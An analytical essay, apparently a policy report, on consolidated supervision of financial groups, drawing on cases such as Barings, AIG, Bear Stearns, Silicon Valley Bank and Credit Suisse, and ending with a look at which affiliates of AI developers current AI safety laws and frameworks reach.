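The approvals renewed a long-running dispute over the exemption. Traditional lenders have long argued that it lets commercial firms engage in banking improperly, according to Reuters' *FDIC clears way for Ford, General Motors to set up industrial banks* (2026). ICBA (2026), the community banks' trade association, opposed both applications. In American Banker's *ILCs rankle banks, but other priorities mute opposition*, one opponent called anything less than equal rules for all bank owners "regulatory arbitrage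 at taxpayer risk". Cathy O'Callahan, who runs Ford Credit, replied that industrial banks face the same rigour as traditional commercial banks and that insured deposits would help fund the company's lending.

O'Callahan's answer is fair as far as the bank is concerned, and a 15 per cent capital ratio is high, but the opponents' complaint is about the owner. Ford does not have to meet the capital rules or the limits on commercial business that apply to a bank holding company, and the FDIC acknowledged in its order that no federal authority supervises Ford on a consolidated basis. The FDIC's right to examine the parent narrows the difference, but how much will depend on whether it sends examiners to Ford's other businesses and what they look for.

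### The commercial parent in European law

O'Callahan also pointed out that Ford Credit already runs two banks in Europe, where a commercial company can own a bank without an exemption. European law calls such a parent a mixed-activity holding company. Supervisors can demand information from it, but they do not consolidate its factories or shops with the bank. Ehrentraud and colleagues describe the result as solo supervision of the bank, plus general supervision of its transactions with the parent and the parent's other subsidiaries.

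A group can also fall under the EU's rules for financial conglomerates, which require group-wide risk management and enough capital for the whole conglomerate. But the rules were written for groups that combine banking and insurance. If the company at the top is not a regulated financial firm, the group normally qualifies only when financial companies hold more than 40 per cent of its total assets. The two groups below own identical banks and insurers, but only one exceeds the 40 per cent threshold.

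| Assets, in billions of euros | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 20 | 20 |
| Insurer | 10 | 10 |
| Commercial businesses | 30 | 170 |
| Financial share of total | 50% | 15% |
| More than 40 per cent? | Yes | No |

Group B could be a large online retailer. Its bank and insurer are as big as Group A's and may depend far more on their parent, for example for computing and customer data. But the conglomerate rules do not apply to Group B because the rest of the group is so large. Supervisors have some discretion to use other measures, but a test based on the financial share of a group will tend to exclude groups in which finance is a sideline.

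The conglomerate rules require groups to report large intra-group transactions, but Ehrentraud and colleagues found no specific provisions in them on sharing data or systems. In October 2021 the European Commission proposed bringing groups headed by financial technology companies under consolidated supervision. Three months later the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities went further and recommended special consolidation rules for groups that mix financial and non-financial services.

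### China's holding companies and Ant Group

China chose the third solution. In September 2020 the People's Bank of China, the central bank, published trial measures that require some groups to put their financial businesses under a licensed financial holding company. The measures apply to companies that control at least two types of financial institution and exceed a size threshold. A group exceeds the threshold if it controls a bank with more than 500 billion yuan of assets. A group without a bank exceeds it if its financial institutions have more than 100 billion yuan of assets or manage more than 500 billion yuan for clients.

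The holding company may only own and manage its investments, and non-financial business can make up no more than 15 per cent of assets. It needs at least 5 billion yuan of paid-in capital, which must also equal at least half the registered capital of the financial institutions it directly controls. To reduce opacity, the measures limit the structure to three levels and bar the financial institutions from owning shares in their parents or in one another. Clients must consent before the group shares their information. The central bank supervises the holding company as a whole, while specialist regulators continue to supervise each institution below it.

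Ant Group, the payments and lending company that grew out of the online retailer Alibaba, was an obvious candidate for a licence. Ehrentraud and colleagues wrote in October 2022 that Ant and Tencent, another technology group, were expected to apply. Five other groups had applied by then, and the central bank had approved two, neither of which was a technology company.

Ant shows how hard it is to fit a technology company into categories designed for financial groups. It owned 30 per cent of a bank, MYbank, so whether it controlled the bank was open to judgement. The measures also did not expressly list payment companies among the financial institutions that count, although Ant was best known for payments. The central bank could overcome both difficulties because regulators could add other types of institution and the central bank could require a holding company on grounds of financial stability.

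Even with a licence, the measures would mainly govern how companies under the holding company share data, staff and computer systems. They contain little about what those companies share with the wider group. Dealings with the wider group must follow market principles, which is easier to check for a loan than for a stream of customer data. The approach therefore works best if most of the group's risks arise inside the financial companies, but many may arise elsewhere when a lender depends on shopping records and shared software.

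### Restriction, segregation and inclusion

Researchers at the BIS were working on this problem before the Chinese licences. In *Regulating big techs in finance*, Carstens, Claessens and colleagues (2021) observed that financial regulation mostly required a company to hold a licence for each line of business. They argued for adding entity-based regulation, which applies to a company because of the kind of company it is, whatever products it sells.

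Ehrentraud and colleagues developed the argument a year later. A technology group uses its customers' data to improve its services, which attract more customers and produce more data, so it can become large very quickly when it enters finance. Its financial companies also depend on the same computers and data as the rest of the group, so a fault in one place can affect all of them. Local failures interrupted services around the world at Meta in October 2021 and at Amazon's cloud business that December. Licensing each company separately does not address such dependencies, and neither does a capital requirement, because extra capital would not have restored the services.

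The paper sorts the possible responses into restriction, segregation and inclusion. Restriction means keeping technology groups out of regulated finance, much as the American ban keeps out commercial firms. Ehrentraud and colleagues accept that this would remove most of the risk but reject it as too intrusive, because customers would lose the benefits of new technology and competition.

Under segregation, technology groups could enter finance if they put all their financial businesses under a separate holding company. In the strictest version, that company could not use the group's technology platforms and could exchange little data or money with the rest of the group, and the parent would have limited influence over it. The Federal Reserve did something similar in 2015, when it restricted transactions between General Electric's finance arm and its industrial businesses. Supervisors can oversee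 a separate financial company fairly easily without having to follow everything else the group does.

But segregation has two weaknesses. Barriers inside a group may fail in a crisis, when outsiders treat the whole group as one business and managers have the strongest reason to move money between its companies. The barriers may also remove the group's reason for entering finance. If a retailer's lending arm cannot use the retailer's data, it is just another lender, and the retailer may decide not to offer loans, in which case segregation has much the same effect as a ban.

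Inclusion goes further into the group and interferes less with its structure. Regulators would create a new category for technology groups with significant financial businesses and place duties on the parent company. The group could go on sharing data and technology, but the parent would have to control how it did so. Among other things, it would have to:

- identify every way in which the financial and commercial businesses depend on each other, and rank each by how much damage a failure would do;
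- document what data they share, for what purpose and within what limits, and make sure that users have consented;
- test regularly what would happen to the financial companies if the group's data or technology became unavailable;
- give the supervisor information on request about any affiliate that performs an essential function for the financial companies, and access to that affiliate if the information is not good enough.

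Ehrentraud and colleagues suggest using several thresholds, with a group qualifying if it exceeds any one of them. Their examples are financial business above 20 per cent of the group's assets or revenue, or above $5 billion. Group B in the European example would qualify because its €30 billion is far above the second threshold, even though its 15 per cent is below the first.

The new duties would fall only on the parent, and group-wide capital requirements would remain an exception. Ehrentraud and colleagues considered it unnecessary and undesirable to supervise the group's commercial subsidiaries directly, except those that supply critical technology to financial firms. The parent would have to make its subsidiaries follow the group's policies, and the supervisor would judge whether it had succeeded.

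They admit that inclusion is harder to carry out than segregation but consider it better suited to the way technology groups work. Another BIS publication, *Big techs in finance*, suggests that combining the two may be desirable in practice. That seems sensible, since a separate financial company would still be useful to a supervisor even if it could share technology with its parent. But inclusion remains a proposal, and the paper contains no evidence of how a technology company would respond or how well a supervisor could check the company's work. The Ford agreements come closest in the United States, since they give the FDIC access to the parent, but they exist only to protect one bank and its insurer.

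### Did FTX repeat BCCI?

The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022 raised the question of group supervision outside banking. In March 2023 Michael Hsu, then acting Comptroller of the Currency, compared FTX with BCCI. He said global crypto firms needed a "lead regulator who has authority and responsibility over the enterprise as a whole", according to Orrick's *Hsu presses for global supervision of crypto* (2023).

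Hsu (2023), in *Trust and Global Banking*, distinguished arbitrage, which regulators can reduce by agreeing on common standards, from the problem that each regulator sees only its own part of an international firm. To overcome that problem, regulators have to supervise the firm together, and one of them needs to see all of it.

According to Hsu, state, federal and foreign authorities had each supervised parts of BCCI and FTX, but neither company had a home authority responsible for the whole. The regulators had no established way to share what they knew, and both companies used more than one auditor. Hsu argued that this let the companies hide fraud and operate with very weak controls, even though each could claim to be regulated. He added that no crypto platform in the world was under consolidated supervision at the time.

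The comparison between FTX and BCCI describes their structure convincingly but is less convincing as an explanation of the fraud. BCCI's fraud went on for four years after a single firm took over the audit, and Hsu noted that not all the facts about FTX had come out. He also described supervisory colleges as a result of BCCI's failure, but BCCI already had a college, which did not act on what it heard. A college for FTX might have done no better unless one member had been responsible for the result.

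Hsu acknowledged that the analogy was imperfect because BCCI was a bank and FTX an exchange, so the remedy would have to come from outside bank regulation. That difference matters more than he suggested. After BCCI, the United States could insist on consolidated supervision because foreign banks wanted to open American branches. A company that serves customers over the internet may not need a branch, in which case refusing it one would be a weak threat. Ehrentraud and colleagues identify the same difficulty with technology groups that offer services in countries where they have no local company. A host country would need some other way to keep such a firm out, such as blocking its website or forbidding local banks to send it money.

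### Arguments against supervising commercial affiliates

The first objection is cost. A group with a small lending business might have to document its data flows, test its systems and answer a financial supervisor's questions across hundreds of companies. Ehrentraud and colleagues accept that inclusion could impose a disproportionate burden on groups whose financial business is small, so they want thresholds. The cost might also discourage companies from entering finance. In August 2026, Nissan withdrew its application for an industrial bank after reviewing the project's "scope, timing and requirements" (Sanneh, 2026, *Nissan pulls ILC application*). But Nissan also had a difficult financial year, so its withdrawal is weak evidence that regulation deterred it.

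A more serious objection is that supervisors lack expertise in commercial businesses. In 1995 an international body of banking, securities and insurance supervisors, the forerunner of the Joint Forum, considered groups that were mainly industrial or commercial. It concluded that supervisors could not apply their rules to a commercial company as they could to an unlicensed financial one, which made it practically impossible to assess the capital of the whole group. A supervisor can estimate how much capital a leasing company needs because its business resembles a bank's, but has no comparable method for a search engine or a car factory. The body also warned that it would be especially hard to judge how far trouble in the commercial businesses might spread to the bank.

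Inclusion avoids part of this problem by dropping the capital requirement and concentrating on shared technology, data and management. But a banking supervisor may be no better at judging a cloud-computing system than at valuing a factory. Ehrentraud and colleagues therefore want the parent's supervisor to work closely with competition and data protection authorities, and perhaps to invite them into its supervisory college. This would bring in the missing knowledge but also add authorities with different aims, and BCCI showed how easily each authority can leave a problem to another.

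The last objection is that if a public authority supervises the parent company, investors may assume that the government will not let it fail. They may then lend to it at lower interest rates and ask fewer questions, which would encourage it to take more risks, a problem economists call moral hazard. American law tries to keep the benefits of deposit insurance inside the bank, and an implied guarantee for the whole group would work against that. Ehrentraud and colleagues mention possible moral hazard as a reason not to supervise commercial subsidiaries directly, but they do not develop the point or give evidence for it.

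The size of this risk probably depends on what the supervisor checks. A capital requirement for the parent may lead investors to believe that an official has judged the company sound. A duty to keep customer data separate or to test backup systems gives them much less reason to think so. Investors could still expect a rescue if the parent were unsupervised, because a government might feel obliged to save a payment service on which millions of people depend.

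## Has consolidated supervision worked?

Consolidated supervision has not reliably stopped large financial groups from failing. In the best-documented failures since BCCI, one supervisor was responsible for the whole group and either knew of serious weaknesses or could have found them, but it acted too late or not at all. These cases are a biased sample, because a supervisor's success in preventing a bad decision does not lead to a public inquiry. Statistical studies, which partly correct for this bias, suggest that closer supervision makes banks safer. But they do not separate the effect of supervising a whole group from the effect of supervising its bank more strictly.

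### Barings, 1995

Unlike BCCI, Barings had a group supervisor in the country where its managers worked. The Bank of England supervised the consolidated group, which consisted of a London merchant bank, a securities company, and subsidiaries and branches abroad. Nick Leeson ran one subsidiary, Barings Futures Singapore. He was supposed to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka futures exchanges, holding positions that offset each other. Instead, for two and a half years, he bet on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices. He also controlled the office that recorded the trades, so he could hide his losses in secret accounts.

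At the end of 1994, Leeson's hidden losses were a little over £200 million, against recorded group capital of about £350 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The group might still have survived at that point, but the losses reached £827 million by 27 February 1995, and closing his positions brought the total to £927 million.

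The clearest warning at Barings was the group's internal lending. Futures exchanges demand cash from traders whose positions lose money, and Leeson got that cash from the rest of the group. Just before the collapse, Barings had sent Singapore twice the whole group's capital to fund a business that managers in London believed was almost riskless.

A strict limit on these transfers might have exposed Leeson, but the Bank of England had relaxed its limits. The official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), criticised a Bank of England official, Christopher Thompson, for two informal concessions. The first let Barings exceed the normal limit on exposure to an exchange, which was 25 per cent of capital, or about £88 million on the capital recorded at the end of 1994. Two reports in The Independent differ on the scope of this concession.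 According to one, it removed the limit for both Osaka and Singapore. According to the other, it was for Osaka, but Barings took it to cover Singapore too.

The second concession, called solo-consolidation, treated the bank and the securities business as a single company. Limits on exposures do not apply within a company, so the bank could lend to the securities business without limit. Consolidation therefore removed a barrier between the bank's depositors and the group's traders. American law avoids this by limiting a bank's loans to its affiliates even when the same authority supervises them all.

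The Bank of England also knew too little about the business. In a House of Lords debate reported in Hansard (1995), Lord Eatwell complained that it had not visited Barings for three years and had ignored warnings from Singapore and the Bank for International Settlements. He spoke for the opposition, which wanted a wider review of bank supervision, but the inquiry also advised the Bank of England to learn more about the non-bank businesses of the groups it supervised. Although the Bank of England was formally Barings' global regulator, The Independent's *Barings report avoids central issue* points out that another body had the real expertise in securities.

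The inquiry held Barings' managers, not the Bank of England, responsible for the collapse, and saw no proof that American-style inspections would have worked better. The Reserve Bank of Australia concluded that statistical returns could not have given much warning, because a quarter of the losses came on a single day, and that supervisors needed to examine how a firm controlled its traders.

### AIG and the Office of Thrift Supervision

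American International Group (AIG) was one of the world's largest insurers, with about $1 trillion of assets. It also owned a small savings bank, so the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the federal agency for such banks, supervised the whole group. European regulators recognised the OTS as the group's supervisor, while state regulators supervised AIG's American insurance companies.

The danger came from AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary that was neither a bank nor an insurer. It sold credit default swaps, contracts in which it promised to pay if bonds or loans defaulted. By 2007 these covered more than $500 billion of debt, including securities backed by American subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit). Many of the contracts required AIG to hand over cash if the securities lost value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG. Both happened in 2008, and on 16 September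 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion to keep it from collapsing.

The OTS could examine AIG Financial Products and had done so, but it did not understand the swaps well enough to see how quickly they could drain the group of cash. In March 2008, after AIG had already taken on the most dangerous contracts, the OTS told AIG's board that the company's oversight of the subsidiary was inadequate and asked for a plan to correct this.

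Scott Polakoff, acting director of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), told the Senate Banking Committee in March 2009 that, in hindsight, the agency should have ordered AIG to stop selling credit default swaps before December 2005. That month, AIG itself decided to stop selling swaps linked to subprime mortgages. Polakoff didn't blame a lack of legal authority. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, concluded in 2011 that the OTS had failed to use its authority effectively. Congress had by then decided to abolish the agency.

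AIG came under group supervision because it owned a savings bank, one of its least important businesses, so an agency built to supervise savings banks had to assess one of the world's largest portfolios of credit derivatives. A control test can put every affiliate under a supervisor's jurisdiction, but it does not ensure that the supervisor has the staff to understand them.

### Why five investment banks volunteered

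The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, ran the most direct test of supervising groups by consent. It had long supervised broker-dealers, the companies that trade securities for themselves and their customers. But no agency had explicit authority over the parent companies of the five largest independent investment banks: Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns.

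In 2004 the SEC created the Consolidated Supervised Entity programme. A broker-dealer could apply to calculate its capital with its own mathematical models instead of the standard rule, but only if its parent agreed to supervision of the whole group. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), firms accepted because the models gave them more favourable capital treatment and because European law required a group supervisor. An American firm without a group supervisor that European authorities considered equivalent to their own could face extra capital charges in Europe or have to put its European companies under a separate holding company.

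This was the same kind of pressure that the 1992 minimum standards had applied to banks, and it worked in the sense that all five firms joined. But while Europe could insist that a group supervisor existed, it could not ensure that the supervisor was good at the job.

Each parent agreed to:

- calculate its capital by the Basel Committee's method, with 10 per cent of risk-weighted assets as the benchmark, and warn the SEC if it was likely to fall below that level;
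- hold enough cash and easily saleable assets to survive a year without unsecured borrowing;
- maintain a documented system for controlling risk across the group;
- report regularly on its finances and let the SEC inspect the parent and any affiliate that had no other principal regulator.

On paper these terms resembled the Federal Reserve's supervision of bank holding companies. But the programme had only about 25 staff for groups that traded around the world. Teams of three monitored each firm, mainly through meetings with its employees, and a separate office of seven handled inspections.

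The SEC also approved four of the five firms before it had finished inspecting them. Its rule required outside auditors to review the firms' risk controls, but SEC staff let the firms' internal auditors do it. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that the staff had no explicit authority to allow this. In March 2007 the SEC began moving responsibility for inspections from one division to another, and the new inspectors completed none in the next 18 months.

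### What the SEC knew about Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five, joined in November 2005. SEC staff already knew that its holdings of mortgage securities had grown for several years and sometimes exceeded the firm's own limits. They also learned that its risk managers were short of staff, at times lacked expertise in mortgages, and worked so close to the traders that their independence was doubtful. The SEC staff discussed many of these problems with the firm but did not make it reduce its mortgage holdings.

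They also knew that Bear Stearns relied heavily on borrowed money. Its assets were about 33 times its shareholders' capital, so a fall of about 3 per cent in the value of the assets would have wiped that capital out. It could still meet the Basel benchmark because that ratio gives assets a lower weight if regulators consider them safer. A simplified firm with similar leverage shows how:

| | Billions of dollars |
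|---|---|
| Total assets | 330 |
| Capital | 10 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 100 |
| Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | 10% |
| Capital as a share of total assets | 3% |

The firm passes the 10 per cent test, but the ratio overstates its safety if securities with low weights turn out to be risky. Bank regulators in the United States also set a limit on total leverage, but the SEC's programme had no such limit.

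The old rule let broker-dealers choose between a limit of 15 to 1 and a different test based mainly on what their customers owed them. It applied to the broker-dealer alone, whereas the figure of 33 to 1 is for the whole group, which the SEC had not previously supervised. Some critics of the programme therefore overstate the change when they accuse the SEC of abolishing the 15 to 1 limit.

In June 2007 two hedge funds managed by Bear Stearns collapsed because of losses on subprime mortgages. The firm had begun to prepare for trouble in November 2006 by arranging more loans backed by securities. It also modelled its cash flows over 60 days, a more realistic period for a panic than the SEC's one-year test. Its cash and easily saleable assets grew from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to as much as $21 billion in early March 2008, far more than the $5 billion it was required to hold.

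That reserve did not last. In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that Bear Stearns was short of cash, and lenders refused to renew even loans backed by good collateral. The SEC had assumed in its test that such loans would remain available. On Friday the Federal Reserve Bank of New York provided emergency money through JP Morgan, because Bear Stearns could not borrow from the Fed directly. On Sunday JP Morgan agreed to buy the firm.

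The SEC Office of Inspector General found no evidence that SEC staff had formally or informally pressed Bear Stearns to raise more capital before March 2008. The staff had acted as if they had no mandate to demand it while the firm's Basel ratio stayed above 10 per cent. They had also never discussed with the boards or senior managers of any of the five firms how much risk each firm was willing to take. But the Inspector General did not try to establish why Bear Stearns collapsed, so the audit does not prove that better supervision would have saved the firm.

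The SEC division that ran the programme called the audit fundamentally flawed, saying that the auditors had not interviewed its senior managers and that their outside expert had spent only three hours with its staff. It argued that it had applied international standards conservatively and that no firm could withstand such a run. It compared its position to having built a ten-foot levee, where the international standard called for eight feet, and then facing a fifteen-foot storm surge. The inspector's office replied that its auditors had spoken to the division's managers weekly and sometimes daily for five months, and that the division had accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it.

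The levee comparison is a fair defence of the liquidity rules, since other regulators had not expected secured lending to stop either. It is less convincing as a defence of the supervision, because the staff had seen specific weaknesses at a particular firm, and a supervisor is supposed to respond to those even when the firm complies with the general rules.

### Was voluntary participation the problem?

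By late September 2008 the programme had almost no firms left to supervise, because Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy, Bank of America had agreed to buy Merrill Lynch, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, told the Senate Banking Committee on 23 September that voluntary regulation did not work, as InvestmentNews' *Cox* (2008) reports. Three days later he repeated this in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), which also confirmed that the programme was ending. He argued that letting firms leave whenever they liked had weakened the SEC's mandate from the start.

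Cox had a point, and it applies equally to voluntary commitments by AI developers. The division's staff also told the auditors that a firm's right to leave created tension whenever staff wanted to impose stricter requirements. They even argued that the holding companies had no capital requirement and only had to report a ratio. Cox wanted Congress to give the SEC the power to set capital and liquidity standards for the parent company, restrict its business if it fell short, and make it sell businesses if necessary.

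But his explanation was also convenient for the SEC, because it put the blame on Congress. Nothing in the audit shows the SEC making a firm demand and Bear Stearns threatening to leave. The SEC had some bargaining power, because a firm that left would have had to return to the ordinary capital rule and find another way to meet the European requirement. The SEC could also have finished its inspections and spoken to the firms' directors without a new statute. And Bear Stearns's capital ratio was above the Federal Reserve's threshold for a "well capitalized" bank holding company, so a compulsory programme with the same standard would not have required more capital.

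A supervisor probably needs legal authority to make a firm do something expensive. The SEC's experience shows how a voluntary programme can discourage supervisors from asking for such changes. But making the programme compulsory would have solved only part of the problem, since the OTS had compulsory powers over AIG and still failed to stop the sale of the swaps.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse, 2023

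Two failures in March 2023 are a better test of compulsory supervision. The Federal Reserve supervised both Silicon Valley Bank and its holding company, so it did not have to rely on another agency to examine the bank. The bank's assets had tripled in two years, mainly because technology start-ups deposited money they had raised from investors. It put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. More than 90 per cent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and asked for far more the next morning, when regulators closed the bank.

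The Federal Reserve's own review, published seven weeks later, concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses, and that when they did identify some, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement that would have required the bank to improve, but never delivered it.

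The Swiss regulator, FINMA, was more active. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse and recorded 382 points that required action, 113 of which it rated high or critical risk. It also completed several enforcement proceedings over scandals and poor risk control. But the bank's conduct changed too little, and customers lost confidence. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy the bank for 3 billion francs. FINMA afterwards asked for stronger tools, including the power to impose fines and to hold named senior managers responsible.

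Credit Suisse also shows how a healthy group figure can hide a weak company within the group. At the end of 2022 the group's main capital ratio was 14.1 per cent, well above the minimum. But much of the parent bank's capital was invested in foreign subsidiaries, and it could not easily turn those investments into cash or sell them at book value. In 2017 FINMA had granted the parent a concession that softened the effect of falling subsidiary values on its own capital ratio. The concession made the parent look stronger in its solo accounts than it was, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry later criticised it.

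Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor responsible for bank supervision after the 2008 crisis, argues in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) that supervision is prone to periodic, significant failures even when the officials in charge want it to be strict. Silicon Valley Bank and the two other large American banks that failed in spring 2023 had mostly complied with the rules that applied to them. Supervision was supposed to catch the risks that the rules missed, but its shortcomings had continued for several years under appointees of both parties.

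He attributes this partly to how hard the result is to measure. An environmental agency can measure a factory's emissions, but a bank supervisor cannot observe the probability that a bank will fail, so it has to use substitutes such as capital ratios and supplement them with judgement. Senior officials have trouble telling whether an examiner's judgement is good, so they issue detailed procedures, which make examiners more consistent but may discourage them from using judgement.

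Tarullo warns against reading too much into a few case studies. His argument explains why supervisors acted late in 2023 better than it proves that supervision must fail. He considers small reforms worthwhile but insufficient, and thinks AI tools for supervisors may eventually be the best hope. Meanwhile, American agencies are cutting back. An October 2025 news report he cites described a Federal Reserve plan to reduce its supervision staff by 30 per cent.

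### Does closer supervision make banks safer?

Case studies cannot show what would have happened with less supervision, so economists have looked for situations in which similar banks received different supervision for reasons unrelated to their condition.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) comes closest to testing group supervision, because it studies American bank holding companies. Supervisors in each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts give extra attention to the district's largest companies, so a mid-sized company may be among the top five in one district when a similar company in a district with many big banks is not. The top-five companies received more hours of supervision than otherwise similar companies. They also had less risky loans and steadier earnings and suffered less in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn lower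 profits.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares federal and state examiners who take turns at the same state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, and banks reported higher capital ratios and more bad loans under federal examiners. Because the schedule determined who examined a bank and when, it is hard to attribute the difference to the banks' own condition. This suggests that the choice of supervisor can matter as much as the text of the rules.

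Kandrac and Schlusche's *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021) examines the effect of reducing supervision. In 1983 the regional office that supervised savings institutions in five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff left rather than move. Examinations became less frequent until the office could rebuild its staff. Institutions in the district took more risks than similar institutions elsewhere, and their failures were costlier.

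Stricter supervision need not reduce lending either. In *The Death of a Regulator*, Granja and Leuz (2024) studied the savings banks that got new supervisors when Congress abolished the OTS, the agency that had overseen AIG. The new supervisors were stricter, but the banks increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10 per cent, perhaps because they had to manage their loans better.

These results strongly suggest that supervision does some good. But the studies compare more supervision with less, or a strict supervisor with a lenient one. They don't compare groups that have a consolidated supervisor with similar groups that have only solo supervision. The holding companies in the first study were all under consolidated supervision, and the extra hours might have helped mainly by improving oversight of their banks. Most of the evidence also comes from ordinary American lenders,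 whereas the hardest cases for consolidated supervision are complex groups that operate in many countries.

The effect of consolidated supervision is hard to isolate because governments usually extend it to a whole class of groups at once, often after a crisis, when much else is changing too. Groups also choose their own structures, so those under consolidated supervision differ in other ways from those outside it. Comparing bank holding companies with the owners of industrial banks, for example, would largely mean comparing banks with carmakers. The case for consolidation therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic of double-counted capital and on the history of groups that exploited gaps between supervisors.

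### Why host countries wanted local capital again

The 1992 standards assumed that a host authority could rely on a capable home authority, but the 2008 crisis damaged that trust. When Lehman Brothers failed, its London companies could not pay their bills because the group had managed its cash centrally from New York. The Icelandic bank Landsbanki had collected deposits in Britain and the Netherlands through branches, which were mainly Iceland's responsibility. When it collapsed, Iceland could not immediately repay foreign depositors, so the British and Dutch governments did. Even a competent home authority may lack the money to help a host country's customers, or may put its own citizens first.

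The SEC had anticipated this in its programme for investment banks. Its liquidity rules required firms to assume that money held in a regulated subsidiary would not be available to the rest of the group in a crisis, because local regulators would not let it leave. If each local regulator expects the others to block transfers, it has a reason to secure the money in its own jurisdiction before a crisis begins.

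In February 2014, the Federal Reserve required foreign banks with at least $50 billion of American assets outside their branches to put their American subsidiaries under a local holding company by July 2016. The holding company had to meet American capital and liquidity requirements and undergo stress tests, which estimate its losses in a severe recession. Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, had argued for such a rule in 2012. Foreign banks had borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve during the crisis, and he did not think American authorities should have to depend on a foreign parent's willingness and ability to send money.

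The European Commission objected that the plan would divide up international banking and might provoke retaliation, but in 2019 the European Union adopted a similar rule. A foreign group with at least two banks or investment firms and at least €40 billion of assets in the EU must generally put those firms under an EU parent company. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among large economies, had agreed in 2015 that the biggest banks should commit part of their loss-absorbing funds to important foreign subsidiaries before a crisis. The amount is 75 to 90 per cent of what each subsidiary would need as an independent group.

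These rules kept consolidated supervision. The host supervises the local holding company and its subsidiaries as a smaller group, while the home authority still supervises the entire group. But the rules make banking more expensive. Suppose a bank has a subsidiary in each of three countries. Each subsidiary might lose 10 in a bad year, and only one has a bad year at a time. If money can move freely between them, a shared reserve of 10 is enough. If each country requires its own reserve, the bank needs 30, and the extra 20 cannot support lending elsewhere.

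The benefit showed when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. Its British business had been a branch until August 2022, when it became a separate subsidiary with its own capital. British authorities could therefore sell it to HSBC for £1 over a weekend, and its customers kept their money without waiting for the American authorities to settle the parent's affairs.

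## Which parts of a technology group do AI safety rules now reach?

American AI safety laws count affiliates' revenue toward a developer's size but place nearly all their duties on the developer alone. European law places its duties on the company that supplies a model under its own name, which can be an affiliate of the company that trained the model. By early October 2026, the California and European laws were in force, and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

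### The groups in late 2026

The table lists the unit that trains each group's largest models. It does not show which companies meet a legal definition, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used. The OpenAI shareholdings come from *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), slides for a July conference in Hamburg.

| Group | Who trains the largest models | Other businesses that use them | Owners, stakes and purchases |
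|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Google DeepMind | Google's search, phone and cloud businesses; YouTube | Minority stake in Anthropic |
| Meta | Its own AI laboratory | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Bought 49% of Scale AI, a data company, in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Its own AI division | Copilot assistants, Azure cloud service | About 27% of OpenAI |
| Amazon | Its own AI teams | Alexa, Amazon Web Services | Minority stake in Anthropic |
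| SpaceX | xAI | The social network X | Bought Cursor, which makes a coding tool, in 2026 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC | ChatGPT and its other products | OpenAI Foundation controls it with about 26%; Microsoft has about 27% |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | Claude and its other products | A trust can come to elect most of the board |

A unit's brand name does not show whether it is a separate company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists Google DeepMind as part of Google. Which company employs the search and cloud teams may therefore determine whether they are covered by the duties of the company that trains Gemini, Google's main model.

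Control is just as hard to judge from the outside. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose. Under the American banking test, anyone with 25 per cent of a class of a company's voting shares automatically controls it. If all of OpenAI's shares carried equal votes, both the Foundation and Microsoft would meet that test. The American AI statutes do not define control, so lawyers could argue either way about whether Microsoft is OpenAI's affiliate.

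Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They began by electing one director, and over time they gain the power to elect a majority of the board. At that point, banking law would treat the trust as controlling Anthropic, whatever the size of its shareholding. But *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* points out that a supermajority of stockholders can restructure or dissolve the trust without the trustees' consent.

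xAI has changed its legal form twice. According to the Future of Life Institute, it became a Nevada benefit corporation in April 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024, but still claimed it in court a year later. A regulator who relied on the company's own court filings would have been wrong about what kind of company it was.

Cursor, which SpaceX has bought, makes a tool that helps programmers write code with AI models, including OpenAI's. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. If Cursor offers its customers xAI's Grok models instead, xAI will be supplying a sister company, whereas before the purchase it would have been supplying an outside one.

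### Whom the safety frameworks bind

Most published safety frameworks state what "we" will do without specifying who is making the promise. This ambiguity matters little at Anthropic, where one company trains and sells the models. At Alphabet or SpaceX, "we" could mean the laboratory, the company that employs its staff or the whole group.

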